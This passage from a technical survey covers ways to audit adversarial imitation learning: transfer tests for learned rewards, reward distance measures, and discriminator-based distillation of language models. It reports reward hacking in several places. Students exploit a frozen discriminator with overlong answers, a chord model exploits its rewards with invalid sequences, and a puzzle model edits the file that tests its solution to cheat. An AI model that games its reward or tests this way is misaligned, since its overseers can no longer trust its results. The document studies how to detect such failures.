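- A distance to expert states that the policy never trained on. The auditor can match the policy's states to those in withheld demonstrations and compute the average distance, with no network involved. The result depends on units, since measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies its contribution by 57, and it counts irrelevant features too. The distance between two sets of the expert's own episodes shows what value to expect from a perfect imitator.

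Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied how to choose training settings when the expert's reward is unavailable. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and concluded that imitation methods are sensitive to their settings, but that a stand-in for the reward is often good enough to choose them. The same stand-in may still be too crude to measure how well a policy imitates, which is more demanding than choosing settings.

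### Tuning on the hidden reward

The true reward, like a side critic, stops being independent evidence once designers use it to make choices. Hussenot and colleagues point out that most imitation research tunes its settings on a reward that would be unavailable in practice, and that if it were available, the policy could train on it directly. Orsini and colleagues' headline scores reflect this kind of tuning, since they are the 95th percentile over randomly chosen settings, which is about what a team could expect from trying 13 settings and keeping the one with the best true return.

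Part of the benefit of such tuning is luck, since the best of 13 noisy scores tends to overstate quality.

The rest of the benefit comes from information about the task that the demonstrations did not provide. A team that tries several reward formulas on Hopper and keeps the one with the highest return will probably choose an always-positive one, which builds in the information that falling over is bad. Żołna and colleagues measured a similar effect when they compared rules for ending episodes early. A rule based on the true reward clearly beat the one based on the discriminator's score, and they treated the true-reward rule as an unrealistic upper limit.

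Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds removes the effect of lucky seeds, but the settings still reflect information from the true return. Designers can avoid both problems by choosing every setting with one of the substitutes, or on other tasks, and computing the true return only after the settings are final.

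## Transfer tests for rewards learned by imitation

A transfer test checks what the discriminator learned, while the hidden reward measures how well the imitating policy does the task. After the run, the auditor freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from random weights and measures the new policy's true return. The auditor can train the new policy in the original environment or in one with different dynamics or a different layout.

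Retraining in the original environment tests whether the reward usefully guides a learner whatever it does, including the clumsy behaviour that the first policy stopped showing long before its run ended. Retraining in a changed environment also tests whether the reward reflects the expert's goal or only the expert's route. If a wall moves, a reward for reaching the far corner still works, but a reward for turning left at the start may not.

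A low return could also mean that the reinforcement learning failed. The auditor therefore trains another policy on the true reward in each environment, with the same algorithm and number of steps. The auditor also compares the results with those of a random policy and of the original imitator, which is run in the new environment without retraining.

### What a failure counts against

When a policy matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. Every step then earns 0.693 under −ln(1 − D), as in the constant-reward control, and zero under ln D − ln(1 − D). A new policy can learn nothing about the task from either reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. A failed transfer test is therefore evidence against the reward,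 and only indirectly against the policy.

The test is directly relevant to critic exploitation because training a new policy on the frozen reward −ln(1 − D) is the policy search used to compute the duality gap. If the new policy earns more of this reward than the original policy but is further from the expert according to fresh critics, the original critic has an exploitable error, though the original policy may never have exploited it.

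In practice, policies and rewards can fail separately. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) learned rewards from Arctic shipping routes and used them to train new agents. Agents trained on the frozen reward from AIRL, Fu and colleagues' method, reached unfamiliar goals in 59.1% of episodes, compared with 8.9% for a random policy. The reward from a related method, PEMIRL, did equally well (59.2%), although the policy trained alongside it reached the goal in only 4.2% of episodes. A plain GAIL discriminator also transferred, at 61.7%, though its results varied much more than AIRL's. Perhaps it transferred because training stopped well short of a perfect match between the policy and the demonstrations, which would have made the discriminator uninformative.

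### How AIRL separates reward from shaping

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. This leaves the best policy unchanged, because the added terms cancel along a trajectory until only −Φ of the first state remains. The terms cancel only if s′ is the state the agent reaches, so a reward that depends only on the state and action can include shaping only through a built-in assumption about where each action leads.

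Suppose an agent starts at a junction, where left leads to a goal and right to a dead end, and it stays wherever it arrives. The true reward is 1 for each step spent at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The long-run value is then 10 at the goal, 0 at the dead end and 9 at the junction. With Φ equal to these values, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left, −9 for going right and 0 for every later step, so the agent correctly goes left. If left is then changed to lead to the dead end and right to the goal, the state-action reward is still 0 for left and −9 for right, so a new policy learns to walk into the dead end.

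AIRL gives the discriminator a special form to prevent this:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)],

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g and h are networks, and π(a|s) is the current policy's own probability for the action. The policy trains on ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a|s). At a perfect match D is still ½ everywhere, but f must now equal ln π(a|s), so f contains information that D does not. In theory this f is the advantage, the difference between an action's long-run value and the state's, which in the junction example is 0 for left and −9 for right. The network h captures the shaping, and the auditor freezes only g.

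The first network, g, must take only the state as input, because a g(s, a) could itself contain shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that g then recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and decomposability requires every pair of states to be connected by a chain of such links.

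A piece that must move to a square of the other colour each turn breaks this condition, because white squares are linked only to white ones. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward on white squares and subtracting 0.9 on black ones does not change the best behaviour. But in a new environment where the piece may stay put, it could remain on a white square and collect the extra 1 at every step. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reanalyses the condition on dynamics in terms of matrix rank.

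### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in two changed environments. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and a moved wall blocked the expert's route. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had learned to run forwards, and the test version had shrunken, disabled front legs. The table gives mean true returns over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories.

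| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward nearly matched the true reward in the maze. On the ant, it produced a crawl on the two hind legs that earned less than half the return achieved with the true reward. The two AIRL rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the reward's inputs. The GAIL row tests a policy, so it can't show how well a frozen GAIL discriminator would have done. On an unchanged two-legged robot, half-cheetah, AIRL's own policy did worse with a state-only reward, returning 892 compared with 1,840 for a state-action reward.

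Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, got a very different result in the same kind of maze. The policy trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward returned −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the frozen reward returned −27.3 in the original maze and −22.7 with the wall moved. The training algorithm probably didn't cause these low returns, because policies trained on two other learned rewards, one fitted to reward labels and the other to comparisons between trajectories, returned −6.30 or better in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's reward was reasonable on the transitions its own policy made but wrong on those a new policy makes early in training.

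### Discriminators that forget poor behaviour

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) tests for this fault directly. Luo, Cao and Yu trained GAIL on half-cheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. Separately, they trained a policy on the true reward and stored its behaviour at each iteration, which gave them samples ranging from poor to good. They scored all the samples with every saved discriminator.

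Early discriminators recognised the low-return samples well, but the converged one gave them higher rewards than the high-return samples. Luo and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since a discriminator in a late round is trained only against good imitations and loses what it learned about bad ones. The late discriminators in Olsson and colleagues' tournament had a similar weakness. A new policy starts out imitating badly, and such a discriminator can no longer score bad imitations correctly.

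The DARL method averages the rewards from about a hundred discriminators saved throughout the run. It also passes states and actions through encoders trained to remove information about the next state, which makes it harder for the discriminator to learn reward shaping that depends on the dynamics.

One test of the frozen rewards trained new policies under varying gravity and measured the share of updates for which the learned and true returns agreed on whether the policy had improved. Agreement by chance would be about 0.5.

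| Frozen reward | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with stored policy data | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

DARL's new policies also earned true returns close to those of policies trained on the true reward. One weakness of the agreement score is that it tests each reward on the sequence of policies that reward produced. A reward whose policies improve steadily is therefore tested on easier comparisons than one whose policies change without steadily improving.

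Without the encoders' extra training objective, DARL could still train a policy in the original environment but learned nothing under changed gravity. This suggests that retraining in the original environment mainly detects forgetting, while detecting shaping requires a change in dynamics.

### Rewards designed for retraining

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) keeps the reward and the discriminator in separate networks. It trains a policy on the current reward, then trains a discriminator to estimate the density ratio between the expert's states and the policy's. It uses this ratio to update the reward network, raising the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits relatively often. Once the policy matches the expert, the reward network stops changing, so the reward doesn't fade away as a plain discriminator's reward can.

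With one demonstration per task, new policies trained on the frozen reward reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on the walker, 102% on half-cheetah and 82% on the ant. An older method without a discriminator, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, did about as well (93%, 92%, 96% and 79%). AIRL's frozen reward failed on half-cheetah, but AIRL had also failed at ordinary imitation in these experiments, so this failure is weak evidence about transfer.

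On the disabled ant, f-IRL's reward led to a return of 141.1 and the maximum-entropy reward to 145.5. The comparison with earlier methods is unreliable. Ni and colleagues' returns for AIRL and for the true reward match those of Fu and colleagues to the decimal, and their GAIL return of −29.9 is the one that Fu and colleagues reported for the maze. Fu and colleagues reported −58.8 for GAIL on the ant.

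Demonstrations from a single environment may not supply enough information to learn a reward that transfers. In the junction example, more demonstrations from the original maze would only show the expert going left again, while one from the swapped maze would rule out a reward for going left as such. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives sufficient conditions for transfer. Demonstrations from at least two experts in sufficiently different dynamics can support transfer to any dynamics, while one expert supports transfer only to small changes. The theory therefore gives no particular reason to expect a reward learned in one environment to pass a transfer test that changes the dynamics drastically.

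Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first collect demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, then choose the dynamics that would most reduce their uncertainty about the reward. Their guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the target environment into account while learning the reward from the source environment. An auditor who uses this method should keep another environment for testing, since the target has already influenced the reward.

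### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

Retraining can miss errors in the reward. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. A new policy goes to A under either reward, and the mistake appears only when A is out of reach. If the true reward is available, the auditor can compare the two reward functions directly. Their measure, EPIC, has three steps:

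1. Choose a distribution over states, one over actions and a "coverage" distribution over transitions.
2. Remove shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

   R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where S, S′ and A are independent random draws.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution. The distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2].

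The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive rescaling, and 1 for opposite rewards. It does not depend on the dynamics, so in the junction example, with every combination of state, action and next state equally likely, the distance between the true reward and the state-action reward is 0.59 whichever way the corridors run.

EPIC comes with a bound on regret, the true return lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one:

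regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio of a transition's frequency under either optimal policy to its frequency under the coverage distribution. The bound applies under any dynamics that satisfy this coverage condition, but it is loose. With K = 10, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 still allows a regret of 160.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do use the dynamics. One version picks any fixed policy, with value function V, and replaces each reward with

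E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state that the environment produces. It then rescales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them. With a policy that chooses at random, both rewards in the junction example become +4.5 for left and −4.5 for right, so their distance is zero. After the swap, the true reward becomes −4.5 for left and +4.5 for right while the learned one stays as it was, so the distance is the largest possible.

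STARC distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and the bounds cover any pair of policies, not only optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret, which differs from Gleave and colleagues' definition. Gleave and colleagues had pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, because all policies get the same reward if actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by defining each distance for one environment. To predict transfer, the auditor has to compute the distance with the new environment's dynamics.

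### Errors outside the chosen distribution

A small EPIC distance can hide an error in states that the coverage distribution rarely includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true maze reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured distances from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. The last column gives the true return of a new policy trained on each reward in the original maze.

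| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a short distance accompanied a good return under every distribution. For Mirage, the distance was almost zero on the expert's transitions, but the new policy performed about as badly as with AIRL. The mixture exposed the error because the expert often gets round the wall, after which the random policy strays from the route. An auditor can improve the test further by adding transitions from the policy retrained on the frozen reward, since optimisation has already directed that policy towards high-scoring states.

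Coverage can also be too broad. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's second step evaluates the learned reward outside its training distribution, where it is inaccurate. For example, drawing s and s′ independently produces some transitions that jump through walls. A large distance may then reflect errors on transitions that can't occur. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws next states from the dynamics, but it has no regret bound.

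An auditor can inspect a learned reward even without a true reward to compare it against. Fu and colleagues plotted AIRL's reward over the floor of the maze and found little shaping. Ni and colleagues plotted rewards meant to make an agent spread evenly over a room. The f-IRL rewards rose with distance from the starting corner, as this requires, but GAIL's discriminator showed a different pattern that would not have spread the agent evenly. A plot like these would also reveal the Mirage spot.

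Because a robot's state has too many dimensions to plot, Gleave and colleagues cite Michaud, Gleave and Russell's *Understanding learned reward functions* (2020) for interpretability methods, and propose comparing rewards learned by different techniques. If several rewards are close together, the regret bound means that inspecting one gives some information about the others. They consider rewards in large clusters more likely to be correct, but rewards learned from the same demonstrations can share an error, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did.

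## Discriminators that reward language models

Adversarial imitation can also train a language model. A discriminator receives a prompt and an answer and learns to tell whether the answer came from the model being trained, the student, or from a teacher, which may be a stronger model or a person. The discriminator's score is the student's reward. The method suits cases where the teacher is a commercial chatbot, because anyone can collect the chatbot's answers but the probabilities it assigns to them are private.

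Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call their version generative adversarial distillation (GAD). They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 user prompts and trained five students from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that outputs one score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt by lowering

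−ln σ(r(x, teacher's answer) − r(x, student's answer)),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and its update makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

### What the best pairwise score measures

The best score is the log density ratio between teacher and student, plus a constant for each prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give a short proof. Fix a prompt, and let τ(y) and q(y) be the teacher's and the student's probabilities of answer y, both positive. For two answers i and j, write d = r(i) − r(j). Pairs made up of these two answers contribute

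τ(i)q(j) ln(1 + e^(−d)) + τ(j)q(i) ln(1 + e^d)

to the average loss. This expression is convex in d, and its derivative vanishes when e^d = τ(i)q(j)/[τ(j)q(i)], which means

d = ln[τ(i)/q(i)] − ln[τ(j)/q(j)].

The score r(y) = ln[τ(y)/q(y)] + c satisfies this for every pair at once, whatever the value of c.

The constant c doesn't affect the student's update, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it makes the average reward a poor measure of divergence. Even with a perfect discriminator, the student's average reward is c − KL(student‖teacher), and c can drift during training. An auditor should use quantities in which c cancels, such as the share of pairs the discriminator ranks correctly.

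### Frozen and jointly trained discriminators

Ye and colleagues compared joint training with a frozen discriminator. For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers, trained a discriminator against that student for two passes through the data, then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Joint training stayed stable for thousands of steps with "no sign of reward hacking".

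They describe the symptom as excessive length, so the claim mainly rules out answers that run far too long. On the 500 test prompts they measured, the jointly trained students' answer lengths showed a milder drift. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
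| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. These figures come from checkpoints that Ye and colleagues chose for a high score from GPT-4o and an acceptable length, so other checkpoints may have drifted further from the teacher. GPT-4o's scoring instructions included the level of detail, which may favour long answers. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers to those of the original and fine-tuned students in most comparisons, which is good evidence of quality but not of a close match to the teacher.

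*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports strong length inflation in standard GAD.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes the same fault in a frozen discriminator whose only inputs were an answer's length and five topics. The discriminator gave long answers high scores, and the policy's answers grew longer. The chance that a random expert answer outscored a random policy answer fell to 0.094 in one setting and 0.057 in another. Refitting the discriminator during training suppressed this failure, but the paper does not claim that refitting protects against other kinds.

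Because these values are so far below one half, reversing the discriminator's ranking would give a test that is right more than 90% of the time. The fooled discriminator therefore provides strong evidence that the policy and the expert differ.

### Training on earlier answers as well

Ma and colleagues tried to make joint training steadier by reusing the student's earlier answers, which they call persistent negatives. They kept a pool of the latest 4,096 comparisons and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trained only on its new answers, and the discriminator got no extra updates. The pool covered about 16 steps of a 748-step run, so it could not keep examples of much older faults.

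The pool also changes what the score estimates. If h is the distribution of the pooled answers, the best score becomes ln[τ/(½q + ½h)] + c. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student now matches it, but the pool is still half A and half B. Without the pool, an ideal discriminator would score A and B equally. With the pool, A scores 0.77 higher, which rewards the student for overproducing A until the pool reflects the student's newer answers.

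Three language models that were not used in training judged the student's answers to four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means the judge rated the student's answers as highly as reference answers. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Judge | Qwen student, GAD | Qwen student, pool | Llama student, GAD | Llama student, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
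| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Ma and colleagues report average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points, with improvement in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. They caution that the 24 comparisons are not independent tests, because they share prompts and reference answers. Two of the judges are Qwen models, as is one of the students, but the largest gains came from the third judge, Gemma, so favouritism towards Qwen can't explain them.

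They also logged how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's new answer. In one run, this accuracy fell below 0.5 six times with ordinary GAD and once with the pool. Below 0.5, the discriminator ranks the student's answer higher more than half the time, as it does when a student fools a frozen discriminator. The accuracy later recovered, which suggests that the discriminator was lagging behind the student more than it suggests lasting exploitation.

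Ma and colleagues also compared the final discriminators from both methods on the same answers, eight for each of 128 withheld prompts, which the student had generated before adversarial training. The two discriminators' rankings of the answers to each prompt had an average correlation of 0.803. The pool had therefore changed the reward somewhat, but Ma and colleagues don't claim that this change caused the better results. The test also doesn't measure how either discriminator scores the answers that its own student learned to produce. An auditor could measure that by scoring both final students' answers with both discriminators.

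### A stable run with a large divergence

Ordinary GAD's pairwise accuracy averaged 0.894 in that run. To see what this implies, let V be the total variation between the teacher's and the student's answers to a prompt. The two distributions share a fraction 1 − V of their probability. With probability (1 − V)², both answers in a pair come from this shared part, where they are interchangeable and the discriminator can be right at most half the time. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its accuracy A satisfies

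A ≤ 1 − ½(1 − V)², and therefore V ≥ 1 − √[2(1 − A)].

For A = 0.894, V is at least 0.54. The same bound holds for averages over prompts, because (1 − V)² is convex. The formula for classifying single answers, 2A − 1, would give 0.79, which is too high because ranking a pair is easier than labelling one answer.

If the discriminator had this accuracy against one fixed student, that student's average total variation from the teacher would be at least 0.54, however smooth its training curves looked. The 0.894 accuracy is an average taken while the student was changing, so the final value could differ. The discriminator may also have memorised teacher answers from earlier passes through the data, which would inflate its accuracy. An auditor would need fresh discriminators and held-out teacher answers to settle both points.

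Answers can be good even when the total variation is large. Suppose every token is one of two symbols, which the teacher picks equally often and the student picks with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Over 300 tokens, this modest difference produces a total variation of about 0.92.

### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Some tasks have an automatic correctness check, called a verifier. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) set the reward to zero if an answer fails the verifier, and otherwise to the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. They evaluated the results with measures other than the discriminator's score.

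- Bug fixing: unit tests measured correctness, and a count of inserted and deleted tokens measured how much of the program changed. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, while the edits stayed about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the verifier alone produced wholesale rewrites.
- Stories: one language model judged stories during training, and GPT-5.5 judged them afterwards. The share of comparisons won against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories on 15 features, such as tone and pacing, and the study compared the frequencies with those of human stories.
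- Number puzzles: the model could edit the file that tested its solution, so a protected copy of the tests measured true success. This rose from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of answers.

The feature comparison is close to a divergence audit. With the verifier alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, so the total variation between the two sources is at least about 0.4. Small samples inflate such figures, so even two samples of 200 stories from the same source would show an average total variation of about 0.12 on a feature with ten equally common values. GPT-5.5 both picked the winners and labelled the features, so its errors could affect both results.

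The puzzle result is a success, but the policy did not imitate the demonstrations exactly. About 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating, so a perfect copy would have cheated at the same rate.

Damani and colleagues also tried verifier training with a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model, and cheating stayed above 96%. They blame the penalty's token-by-token form, but a simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak. If the fine-tuned model cheated as often as its demonstrations, 10% of the time, raising that rate to 96% could add as little as 2.05 nats of KL divergence. At the largest penalty weight they tried, 0.01, that would lower the reward by only 0.02, while passing the tests adds 1.

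A discriminator that received full stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the student's stories swung widely during training. Short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone worked better as input. An audit based on the same descriptions would miss whatever they omit.

### Chords for a live melody

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time. When they rewarded only how well the chords fit the melody, the model repeated a few safe chords. They added a discriminator that compares the model's chord sequences with those in human-composed songs.

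In the table, harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct patterns.

| | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unfamiliar songs | Diversity, unfamiliar songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| With discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
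| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity close to that of the original songs, but harmony stayed far below theirs. Because harmony lies between 0 and 1, the gap of 0.23 on the test songs is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the model's accompaniments and the originals. The discriminator received only the chords, so it could not detect a poor fit with the melody, and a fresh critic would need both the chords and the melody.

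The diversity score isn't fully independent of the reward models, because it uses the chord encoder from one of them. As an outside check, twelve experienced musicians rated the new model significantly higher than an earlier system for speed of adaptation and sense of control. The two systems also differed in training data and in a bonus for randomness, so these ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

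Another experiment shows that updating the discriminator during training is not enough to prevent exploitation. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalties for breaking basic musical rules, the model exploited the remaining rewards with invalid chord sequences. This may be because the discriminator was frozen for most of training. In the main run, after a warm-up, it updated only when the policy's average reward from it exceeded a threshold, which happened 27 times in 800 policy updates. Damani and colleagues likewise paused their discriminator whenever its accuracy was at least 80%.

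### An audit for text

The auditor collects teacher answers to prompts that the run never used, samples new answers from the final student and splits the data by prompt. The fresh discriminators should come from a different model family than the student, because GAD's discriminator begins as a copy of the student and another network with the same pretraining may miss the same differences.

Length and layout need separate controls, because any competent discriminator will use them. The auditor first trains a simple classifier on token counts, headings and lists alone. Fresh discriminators then score the full answers. Other fresh discriminators score the same answers with formatting removed and only the first 200 tokens kept, using only pairs in which both answers are longer than that. Suppose these three tests rank 75%, 90% and 60% of pairs correctly. The formula above gives total variations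 of at least 0.29, 0.55 and 0.11, ignoring sampling error. Length and layout would account for much of the detectable difference, but some would remain in the words. The last figure applies only to prompts with two long answers.

Outside judges add evidence about quality, and drawing them from several model families reduces the risk that they share a preference. Ye and colleagues' automatic judge, GPT-4o, may favour the teacher's style because it has the same developer as the teacher and also wrote the reference answers. To test for length bias, the auditor can add redundant sentences to some teacher answers and see whether their scores rise. The auditor can also have people rate a subset blind.

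### A teacher with known probabilities

If the teacher has open weights, this audit becomes a known-divergence test, because the auditor can compute its probabilities while the training run receives only the teacher's text. The teacher and student should split text into tokens in the same way. Ye and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as a teacher in one experiment, but their Llama students use an incompatible tokenizer. A smaller Qwen2.5 student would avoid the problem.

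For M answers sampled from the student, the simplest estimate of KL(student‖teacher) is

(1/M) Σ_m ln[q(y_m)/τ(y_m)].

The estimate's expected value is the exact KL, and its variance is Var[ln(q/τ)]/M. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this variance is often high and that the estimate can even be negative. Schulman's popular alternative adds τ/q − 1 to each term, which keeps every term non-negative without changing the expected value, but its variance can be unbounded.

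Their own estimator keeps the sampled answers but replaces each token's log ratio with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point:

(1/M) Σ_m Σ_n KL(q(·|first n − 1 tokens of y_m) ‖ τ(·|first n − 1 tokens of y_m)).

The estimator has the same expected value, and its variance is never higher. It needs no extra passes through either model because both already output a probability for every possible next token.

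In the two-symbol example, the KL is 0.020 nats per token, or 6.0 nats over 300 tokens. The simple estimate has a standard deviation of 3.4 nats per answer, so 100 answers give a standard error of 0.34 nats. The second estimator has no error here because the next-token distributions never change. In real models, these distributions depend on the preceding text, so some variance remains.

The simple log ratios also give total variation, as the average of max(0, 1 − τ/q) over the student's answers. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 independent answers give a standard error of at most 0.016. The auditor must compute all probabilities with the temperature and other sampling settings used to generate the text. If the teacher's sampler discards unlikely tokens, some student answers may have a teacher probability of zero, which makes the KL infinite.

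The auditor can use these exact values to test the reward directly. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in an ideal discriminator's scores equals the difference in ln(τ/q), so the auditor can plot the trained discriminator's score differences against the exact ones at each checkpoint. Repeating Ye and colleagues' frozen-discriminator run with this teacher would deliberately create a case where the student exploits its discriminator. The student's score should rise while the sampled KL stops falling or grows, and the auditor can then check whether the fresh discriminators detect the exploit.
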